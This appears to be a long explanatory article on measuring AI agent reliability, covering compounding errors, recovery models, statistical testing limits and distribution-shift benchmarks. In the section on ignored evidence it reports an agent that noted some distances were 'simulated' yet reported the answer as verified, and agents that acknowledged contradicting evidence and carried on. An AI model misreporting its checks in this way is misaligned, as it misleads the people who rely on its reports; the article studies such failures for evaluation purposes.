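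Errors can compound even in a stable system, where a disturbance dies away if nobody touches the controls. The proof uses two machines, each with an expert who keeps it steady but would destabilise the other. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which machine it has. Doing nothing would be safe on both, but it would not copy the expert. Any smooth imitation of the expert destabilises one of the two machines, and small errors then grow. In a simulation of such a system, random actions did worse than the trained systems at first but better in the end, because their errors did not build up.

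The theorem covers systems that learn only from demonstrations, don't know the machine's dynamics, and respond smoothly and predictably to the current situation. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the problem. One is action chunking, in which a robot commits to several actions before it reacts to new observations. Others are diffusion models, which choose actions in a more complex random way, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and wider data collection as remedies. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that if the machine itself is unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can guarantee that errors won't grow exponentially.

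| Result | Main assumptions | Growth of the extra cost with length *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Fixed error rate per step, no recovery | *n*² |
| Ross and colleagues (DAgger) | Expert labels the system's own situations and can recover cheaply | *n* |
| Foster and colleagues | System can match the expert exactly, expert is consistent, parameters are shared | *n* |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, smooth and simple imitator, unknown dynamics, demonstrations only | Exponential |

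The exponential result describes the worst case. Foster and colleagues also trained a simulated walking robot, whose actions are continuous, and its performance relative to the expert did not get worse as runs got longer. A developer can't tell from the theory alone whether the worst case applies to a given robot, so test runs should be as long as real tasks.

### Errors in a language model's history

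A language model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so its errors can affect later steps even if nothing outside the conversation has changed. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues designed an experiment to separate this effect from the effect of a long conversation history.

Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an earlier error did not by itself make a later turn wrong. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history, controlling the share of wrong answers and keeping the length the same, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

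Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text. Another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a history full of wrong answers. Length alone also lowered the accuracy of smaller models, which did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with a perfect history. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but wrong answers in the history still lowered their accuracy.

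Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct results, or because the experiment removed their earlier reasoning from the history. Most leading models now reason this way, so the effect may be much weaker in current agents than in the ordinary chat models of 2025.

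Telling a model to check its previous total first had mixed results. It helped Gemma3 models in early turns, but the checks filled their context window sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made mistakes in the checks. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. This suits a running total, where the last answer contains everything the model needs, but an agent that loses its early instructions could do worse.

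Adding numbers is also much simpler than most agents' work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three sets of more realistic tasks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in those tasks is subjective.

### Errors in the work an agent leaves behind

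An agent also changes files, and a new conversation does not undo those changes. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such changes with 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects, arranged in 100 chains of bugs that affect overlapping parts of the same code. The researchers tested seven models, each with three ways of managing its history. In one condition, the agent started each bug with a repository (a project's collection of code) that contained the original developers' fixes for all the earlier bugs. In the other, it started with the code as its own earlier edits had left it.

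On average, the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from the correct repository and 36.5% when they continued from their own edits. All 21 combinations of model and method did worse when continuing from their own edits. The next table shows results for three of the models, averaged over the three methods, on the 97 chains with exactly three bugs.

| Model and starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
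|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, correct repository | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5, own edits | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correct repository | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, own edits | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, correct repository | 44.3% | 48.8% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, own edits | 44.7% | 24.7% | 15.1% |

When the agents started from the correct repository, they succeeded more often on later bugs, so the later bugs were no harder in themselves. The conversation history did not cause the loss either. The agents started a new conversation for each bug, and keeping the old one made almost no difference (36.9% instead of 36.5%).

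The share of chains in which an agent fixed every bug fell only slightly, from 20.0% to 17.0%. Combining this with the results by position gives a rough picture of where the decline occurred. After their own edits, the agents fixed the third bug in about 22% of chains, and in most of those they had also fixed the first two. In chains where they had failed on an earlier bug, they fixed the third at most about 12% of the time after their own edits, compared with at least 55% when they started from a correct repository. Nearly all the decline therefore came after a first failure. The 100-step example had the same pattern.

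Where Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to an earlier edit of one shared file, incomplete edits outnumbered excessive ones by about nine to one. In one chain, the proper fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. A later fix was correct in itself but failed its test because it depended on the missing changes. In another chain, the agent rewrote three unrelated files, and a later fix to two of them failed all eight of its tests.

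Some of the gap may come from the tests. Jin and colleagues note that a later test sometimes checks for behaviour that no earlier bug report mentioned, so an agent could not have known to add it. They also count 318 of 663 later failures as "chain errors" because the same model had fixed the same bug when it started from the correct repository. Some of these failures are probably ordinary inconsistency, since an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. The researchers chose chains with overlapping code and removed those that were too hard, so a project with unrelated bugs should show a smaller drop.

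SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 larger tasks from seven projects, shows a similar gap. According to Peng and colleagues, agents scored about 80% or more when they started each task from a correct copy of the project, but the best score was 38% when they worked through the tasks continuously. One agent's score on the scikit-learn project fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

### A model with three states

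A simple model shows how much recovery is worth. At any step, a run is in one of three states:

- **Clean:** it contains no uncorrected error.
- **Contaminated:** it contains an error in its files, its history or its assumptions, but can still succeed.
- **Failed:** it can no longer succeed.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of contamination. The operating system rejects an agent's command, but the agent overlooks the error and issues further commands that depend on the first. The run can still succeed if the agent checks the result in time.

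Let ε be the chance that a clean run becomes contaminated at the next step. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability *r* and fails with probability *f*. If *C* and *D* are the chances that a run is now clean or contaminated, then after one more step

new *C* = (1 − ε)*C* + *rD*

new *D* = ε*C* + (1 − *r* − *f*)*D*.

A run starts with *C* = 1 and *D* = 0, and its chance of surviving is *C* + *D*. The next table shows this chance after 100 steps when ε is 1%. A reader can reproduce it in a spreadsheet with one row per step.

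| Chance of recovery per step (*r*) | Survival if contaminated runs fail at 10% per step | Survival if they fail at 2% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 60% |
| 10% | 63% | 87% |
| 30% | 79% | 94% |
| 50% | 85% | 96% |
| 90% | 91% | 98% |

In a long run, the share of errors that end in failure is *f*/(*f* + *r*). If *f* and *r* are both 10%, half of the errors do no lasting harm, and the run survives about as often as one with half the error rate and no recovery. The first improvements in recovery help most. Raising *r* from 0% to 10% adds 22 percentage points in the middle column, while raising it from 50% to 90% adds 6.

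With no recovery and a 2% failure rate, 60% of runs survive, but only 37% finish without an error, which is the independence baseline. The other 23% finish with an error that nobody has noticed, so they are also failures if the accounts have to be exactly right.

The rates in the table are invented. A tester could estimate real ones by planting an error, such as a wrong figure in a file, partway through a task and recording how often the agent corrects it and how often the task fails. The model also treats an old error as no harder to correct than a new one, which is optimistic if later work depends on the old error.

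### Evidence that agents ignored

An agent can correct an error only if some evidence reveals it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs from two public collections. Nearly all the runs came from two systems in which several agents answer questions together.

The first error typically came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure. An agent acted on it in only 7 of those. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent assigned to verify an answer noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified.

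Noticing a problem was not enough to fix it either. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response to the error, usually a new plan or another attempt, came in 34. None of the responses fully removed the error. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the problem came back in another form. Returning to an earlier saved state would have been enough to fix the error in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it after going back.

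Anthropic's Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and the study reports no human check of these labels. It compares Claude's judgement with people's only on where the error began. Other researchers had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's starting point was within one step of theirs in 59% of these. The two are not meant to match exactly, because an error can enter before the step that makes it decisive. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that a model's annotations agreed well with people's on 40 runs with a different set of labels, but that result does not show that the 72% is accurate. Evidence is also easier to recognise for a reader who knows that the run failed.

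The study includes only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents recover and can't be used to estimate *r*. It leaves out any runs that succeeded because agents noticed and corrected their errors. Useful evidence was often available when recovery failed, so there is room to improve recovery.

### Why the hazard rate can still fall

METR's data fit a hazard rate that falls during a task, whereas one might expect it to rise if errors make later errors more likely. But a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling rate even when errors compound.

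In the three-state model, every run starts clean, so the hazard rate starts at zero. It rises as some runs become contaminated, then levels off. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a 5% chance of contamination per step, and half are easy, with a 0.2% chance. At each step, a contaminated run has a 10% chance of recovering and a 10% chance of failing. The hazard rate rises towards 2.2% per step on the hard tasks and 0.1% on the easy ones, and never falls on either.

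Across all tasks, the failure rate per step rises to about 1.0% by step 15, then falls to about 0.35% by step 100. By then most runs on hard tasks have failed, and the remaining runs are mostly on easy ones.

To find out whether an agent's errors make its later work worse, a tester has to compare how well the agent performs the same step after a clean start and after its own earlier work, as Jin and colleagues did.

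## What a given amount of testing can show about a failure rate

The calculations so far treated failure rates as known, but in practice a tester has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. A test with no failures shows only that the true failure rate is probably below some limit, which depends on the number of independent trials.

### The procedure for ordinary random testing

In ordinary random testing, the tester draws cases at random from the conditions of use and counts the failures. A trial is one run of one case or, for a self-driving taxi, one unit of distance.

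1. Fix the version of the system, including its model, instructions, tools and settings.
2. Write down what counts as a failure, the highest tolerable failure rate and the confidence required, which is usually 95%.
3. Draw cases at random from records of real use, or from the closest available substitute. The developers should not have seen them.
4. Decide how many trials to run and how many failures the system may have and still pass.
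5. Run each case once from a clean start, and grade every run in the same way. Count crashes and unfinished runs as failures.
6. Calculate the highest failure rate that is consistent with the result, and report it with the version and the conditions.
7. If the system does not pass and the developers change it, draw new cases and start again.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this is close to exp(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* = −ln 0.05 = 2.996. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that

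*p* ≤ 3/*n*, approximately.

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. Showing a success rate of at least 99.9% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,600 for 99% confidence.

The 95% confidence level describes the test. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be less than 5%. This is different from a 95% probability that the system is good enough, which also depends on how good the system seemed before the test.

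Failures raise the limit. With one failure, the tester looks for the rate at which the chance of zero or one failure is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

The solution is about 4.7/*n*. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

| Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Limit after 3,000 trials | Trials needed to show 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 0.10% | 3,000 |
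| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 0.35% | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 0.57% | 17,000 |

Extending a test after seeing a failure makes a bad system more likely to pass. Suppose a tester sees one failure in 3,000 trials and runs another 1,700 in order to use the second row. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the original test, but about a 7.7% chance of passing either the original or the extended one.

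A test plan should allow for some failures from the start. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials is ten times better than a required limit of one in 1,000, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials, and so of not passing a plan that allows no failures. If the plan is 4,700 trials with one failure allowed, that chance drops to about 8%, and the chance of passing a system at the limit is still 5%.

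The number of trials needed grows quickly as the permitted failure rate falls. Testers would need 150,000 edits without an error to show that the document-editing agent gets no more than one edit in 50,000 wrong. They would need 9 billion tasks without a deletion to show that a system meets the limit of one deleted database in 3 billion tasks. Even at 100 million tasks a day, that would take 90 days of full use, so ordinary testing could not show it before release.

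### The miles needed for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

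Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its failure rate accurately, or to show that it was better than human drivers. The figures below are for 95% confidence.

| Aim of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
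| Show a rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test needs so many miles because chance can easily hide a small improvement. Over 11 billion miles, the better cars would cause about 99 deaths and human drivers about 124. Random variation in the cars' total alone is around ten deaths either way, so a much shorter test could not reliably detect the difference. For cars that are 5% better, the required distance rises to 215 billion miles.

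Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show safety from deaths and injuries by test driving alone. Crashes are more common, so testing for them takes fewer miles, and a larger fleet can drive those miles sooner. With 3,000 cars driving just as constantly, 275 million miles would take five months, and 11 billion about 17 years. But a fleet that large is usually already carrying passengers, so much of the evidence would come after release. The figures are also optimistic because they treat the human death rate as exactly known and unchanging, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

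### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Targets in aviation are far stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once in 10 billion hours. At that rate, a tester would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies.

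The two NASA researchers examined several ways to avoid so much testing. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement with a reliability growth model. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

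Another approach was to run three separately written versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. At one input a second, the voting system would fail about once in 100 million hours. If the failures aren't independent, its chance of failing in one hour could be from zero to about 1%. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program is equally reliable. The same objection applies to an agent whose work is checked only by another copy of the same model.

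Supplying inputs faster than in normal use can shorten testing when a system receives few of them. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.1 million. Flight controls receive too many inputs to benefit. Some agents' tasks are closer to the system with one input a day, since a tester can run many simulated copies at once.

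Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for *t₀* hours without failing. With their choice of starting assumptions, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is

*t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. After *t₀* failure-free hours, the same assumptions give a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/*t₀* per hour, which matches the rule of three. A 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of observation first.

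A good record with other products is limited evidence that a new one will be reliable. If a company's last ten products all met their target and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will. Debugging has diminishing returns because testing tends to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first. In one program Littlewood and Strigini studied, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the mean time to failure reached by then. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

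The lowest failure rate that testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can afford. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. By 2011, cheaper computers had made longer simulated tests possible, but the quality of the simulation and the grading then mattered more.

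### Conservative Bayesian inference

Road tests are rarely the only evidence about a car. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Strigini, Bishop, Povyakalo, Zhao and others, combines earlier evidence with results from operation.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate before the test. When failures are rare, the answer can depend on details of that distribution that nobody can justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this value". The calculation then uses the prior that, among those consistent with this belief, gives the least support to the claim being assessed.

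*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to the RAND example. In the paper, a hypothetical company aims to build a car 100 times safer than human drivers. Before any road testing, an assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal, perhaps because engineers have verified a simple backup system that can stop it safely. The road test only has to show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

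Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence, *g* the death rate the company aims for and *p* the human death rate. For a record without deaths, the most pessimistic prior puts a probability of θ on a rate of exactly *g* and the rest on a rate just above *p*. A car much worse than *p* would probably have killed someone during the test, so a clean record does least to rule out one that is only slightly too dangerous. The miles needed for a 95% probability that the car is safe enough are

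*n* = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ)/(*p* − *g*),

where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95%.

When θ is 90%, *n* is 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million that the rule of three requires. When θ is 10%, *n* is 476 million miles. The two methods agree when θ is about 50%, and the formula requires no driving when θ is 95%.

The saving of 206 million miles therefore depends on having good reasons to be 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues call justifying such strong beliefs an unsolved problem. The method also assumes that the death rate is constant, each mile is independent of the others, and neither the car nor its conditions change. No amount of driving without a death can support a limit on the death rate below the company's goal, because the assessor's statement gives no reason to expect a lower rate.

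The method is severe after a failure. If the car causes one death, the rule of three's counterpart rises from 275 million miles to 435 million. The conservative figure rises from 69 million to about 1.56 billion. The most pessimistic prior now assumes that a car meeting the goal would have the lowest death rate anyone thinks possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one in 10¹⁵ miles. A death would then be extremely surprising in a good car, so it counts heavily against this one. With *l* for that lowest rate, the formula is approximately

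*n* = ln(19 × (1 − θ)*p*/(θ*l*))/*p*.

The records must also describe failures in enough detail to identify their type. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the assessor sets a lowest possible value only for the total failure rate, one failure of a known type reduces the conservative confidence to zero. No amount of failure-free operation restores it, because a good monitor might never fail in that way. If the records show a failure but not its type, confidence can recover. Less information then gives a more favourable result, which Salako and Muhammad call "dangerously optimistic". If the assessor instead sets a lowest possible rate for each type of failure, confidence can recover in both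 cases.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

When testers run each task several times to separate capability from reliability, they report the results in two main ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Testers average both across tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents.

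Pass@k suits work such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out a correct attempt, while pass^k suits work in which every attempt affects a customer.

Suppose that an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 90%. Its pass^8 is

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8⁸ = 58%,

and its pass@8 is almost 100%. Raising the average to the eighth power gives only 43%, because the average hides the difference between tasks, as it did in APIFlow-Bench. But 43% is the right answer to another question. It is the chance that the agent succeeds on eight tasks drawn at random, which is closer to what a business with eight different customers would experience.

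To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task *n* times, counts the *c* successes, and calculates what share of all possible sets of *k* runs contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With 16 successes in 20 runs, this gives a pass^8 of 10%. The more obvious estimate, 0.8⁸, gives 17% and is too high on average. For pass@k, the tester subtracts the share of sets that contain only failures from 1. As Wang and colleagues note in their study of failed runs, both estimates assume that earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones.

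In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 simulated business tasks 20 times each. The tasks included changing a hotel booking and processing a refund. An attempt passed only if it left the right records and made no unwanted changes.

| Model | Average success | All 20 attempts succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

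The average success rates of Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 differ by 9 percentage points, but the shares of tasks they solved every time differ by 30 points. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts (pass@20), so a buyer who saw only that figure would badly overestimate how dependable it is.

### Clustered trials

As with METR's tasks, a tester learns less from repeated runs of one task than from single runs of different tasks, because runs of the same task tend to have the same result. The usual measure of this agreement is the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if all runs of any given task have the same result.

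*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the standard formula. If a tester runs *n* tasks *m* times each, the results are worth about

*nm*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With 300 tasks, ten runs of each and a ρ of 0.5, this is 3,000/5.5, or about 545. If all 3,000 runs succeed, the rule of three gives a limit of roughly 0.55% for new tasks of the same kind, instead of 0.1%. This is only approximate, because a test without failures gives no way to measure ρ.

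Repeating each task more times soon adds little. A hundred runs of each task would raise the effective sample size from 545 to 594, and it can never exceed 600. Running 3,000 different tasks once each would give an effective sample size of 3,000. Repeats are still useful for studying inconsistency, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) does using the intraclass correlation. Repeats also count in full if the agent will only ever do those 300 tasks.

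Repeated runs of the same task provide less information about new tasks when a model's results on each task are more consistent. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's 10,140 runs produced a standard error of 1.91 percentage points, about what 610 independent runs would give. This implies a correlation between runs of the same task (ρ) of about 0.8. Kimi-K3's runs were equivalent to about 1,020 independent runs, with a ρ near 0.5.

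A low correlation can matter too. In a study of errors in an agent's stored records, *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports 360 runs based on 36 facts, with a correlation (ρ) of only 0.077. One difference was just statistically significant when the runs were treated as independent, but the standard correction for clustering widened its margin of error to include zero. The order of failures can also matter. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), failures in a row call for more further testing than the same number spread out.

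### How these calculations go wrong

A common mistake is to reuse one test set. If developers fix every failure and rerun the same 3,000 cases, they will eventually get a clean result, even if the system still fails as often on other cases. Using new cases for each version prevents this, but a version can still pass by luck, and the chance that at least one does grows with the number tried. If a team tests 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, on 3,000 new cases each, there is a 64% chance that at least one has no failures. To keep that chance at 5%, the team would have to require about 6,000 clean trials from each version.

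The grader may also be wrong. If it misses 30% of failures, the limit after a clean test rises from 3/*n* to about 4.3/*n*. If it wrongly fails one good run in 1,000, a perfect system has a 5% chance of a clean result in 3,000 trials. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the grader in their own benchmark can miss failures. It compares the final database with the correct one, so it can pass an agent that broke the shop's rules by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm.

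Asking an AI grader the same question several times may not help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from a range of models on one benchmark, and the ratings were so strongly correlated that ten gave less information than two independent ones. A better check is to give the grader runs with known failures. If it catches all 300 of a varied set, the rule of three puts its miss rate for failures of that kind at about 1% or less.

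Test results also support a reliability claim only for the version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can raise the failure rate by any amount. Salako and Muhammad describe newer conservative methods that can reuse evidence from before a change, but these methods need additional evidence, such as evidence that the change was an improvement.

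Zhao and colleagues applied reliability growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. The best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe, because the latest change to the car may have broken the trend, and the model cannot reflect this until another failure occurs.

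Finally, the test cases may not match the conditions of use. In the taxi example, one traffic signal in 1,000 is dark on an ordinary day, so a test of 3,000 random signals would include about three dark ones. If the taxi handles every signal correctly, its overall error rate on ordinary days is at most about 0.1%. But three correct crossings at dark signals are consistent with an error rate as high as 63% at those signals. To show 99.9% success at dark signals, the tester would need about 3,000 of them.

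## Testing under conditions the system was not trained on

A random sample of ordinary use contains few unfamiliar situations. To find out how a system handles them, a tester has to seek them out or create them. There are four main ways to do so.

| Method | Taxi | Agent | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out places, periods or groups of users | Train without footage from Boston, then test there | Test on accounts from clients whose files the developers never used | Reliance on peculiarities of the training data | Conditions that the held-out groups also lack |
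| Alter the inputs | Add glare, or move a camera | Reword the instructions, or rename a ledger's columns | Which change causes the errors | Changes that nobody thought of |
| Inject faults | Freeze one camera's image | Make a tool time out or return half a file | Whether the system notices a fault and recovers | Faults that are not on the tester's list |
| Use a new environment | Drive in a new city with a safety driver | Work on a copy of a new customer's records | Problems that nobody listed, including combinations | The cause of a failure, because many things change at once |

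The methods work best together. If a taxi drives badly in Boston, its developers can alter recordings from Phoenix one feature at a time, adding snow or narrowing the lanes, until they find the cause.

### Held-out places, periods and users

A held-out group is unfamiliar only if the developers never used it to train the system, choose between models or adjust settings. A team that tries 30 versions in Boston and keeps the best one has adapted its system to Boston, even if it trained none of them on Boston footage.

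The number of groups, such as cities, also limits what the test can show. A taxi that drives well in ten new cities may have crossed a million junctions, but the sample is still only ten cities. If the tester picked them at random, up to 26% of similar cities could still cause trouble, at 95% confidence.

Pan and colleagues point out that the ranking of agents can change depending on how a tester builds the held-out set, samples tasks and grades results. It is therefore worth dividing the data in more than one way, such as by client and by month, and choosing the divisions before seeing any results.

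Buyers of an agent built on a general language model usually can't hold out material for testing, because the model's developer has already trained it on a large part of the internet. The closest substitutes are private material and material written after training ended.

### From ImageNetV2 to "accuracy on the line"

Image recognition researchers have long compared accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Although they had tried to reproduce the original conditions, models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. The models' accuracy rankings hardly changed, and gains on the old test set came with larger gains on the new one.

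*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use, such as new hospitals, new wildlife cameras and satellite images from later years. In one, the task is to detect tumour tissue in microscope images. A standard model was right about 93% of the time at the hospitals in its training data and about 70% of the time at a new one.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) then compared many models under many shifts. They plotted each model's accuracy in familiar conditions against its accuracy in unfamiliar ones, on a scale that stretches values near 0% and 100%. Under many of the shifts, including new wildlife cameras and ImageNetV2, the points fell close to a straight line. The relation was much weaker for the tumour images and for some artificial distortions of small photographs.

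Where such a line exists, a developer can use it to predict how much accuracy a new model will lose, but only after testing several other models in both conditions. The line is more useful for comparing models with very different accuracy than for choosing between models with nearly the same accuracy, such as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained.

A good average can also hide groups of unfamiliar examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar examples do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched popular test collections for such groups and found them, sometimes covering more than half of a collection's unfamiliar examples. Shortcut learning would produce this result, because a model that relies more on a cue does better where the cue holds and worse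 where it doesn't. Since the researchers were looking for such groups, their result does not show how often a new site will resemble one.

### Altering a robot's scene and instructions

LIBERO is a set of simulated household tasks for robot arms. By 2025 the leading models completed more than 90% of them, but the test scenes closely resembled the training demonstrations. Two projects that year altered the scenes.

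*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Success rates could fall from above 90% to zero. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the instructions, the lighting, the background and the sensor noise. Modest changes to the viewpoint or the robot's starting position could reduce success rates from 95% to below 30%.

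Rewording the instructions did much less harm, but this is weak evidence of robustness because further tests in *LIBERO-Plus* showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely. In *LIBERO-PRO*, models repeated the movement they had learned even when the researchers replaced the target object with an irrelevant one or made the instruction meaningless.

Testers should pair each change that shouldn't affect the system's behavior with one that should. For example, if an agent still pays an invoice correctly after someone renames the "Amount" column "Total", the tester should also check that it doesn't pay when the instruction says to hold the payment.

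π0.5, which also dates from 2025, ignored its instructions in a similar way when Gerigk and colleagues swapped the camera positions. Newer robot models may do better on these tests.

### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues applied several of these methods to agents. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and running code, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found wrong answers or ambiguous wording in them. The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The procedure had six parts:

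1. Run each task five times under identical conditions, with the setting for deliberate randomness at zero where the model allows it.
2. Repeat the tasks with five new wordings of each instruction. GPT-4o wrote these to resemble real typing, with abbreviations, sentence fragments and minor typing errors.
3. Change the format of data and tools but not their meaning, for example by writing "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00" or renaming a field.
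4. Inject faults, such as time-outs and server errors, into tool calls.
5. Ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100.
6. Have GPT-4o check the record of each task for broken rules and rate how serious they were.

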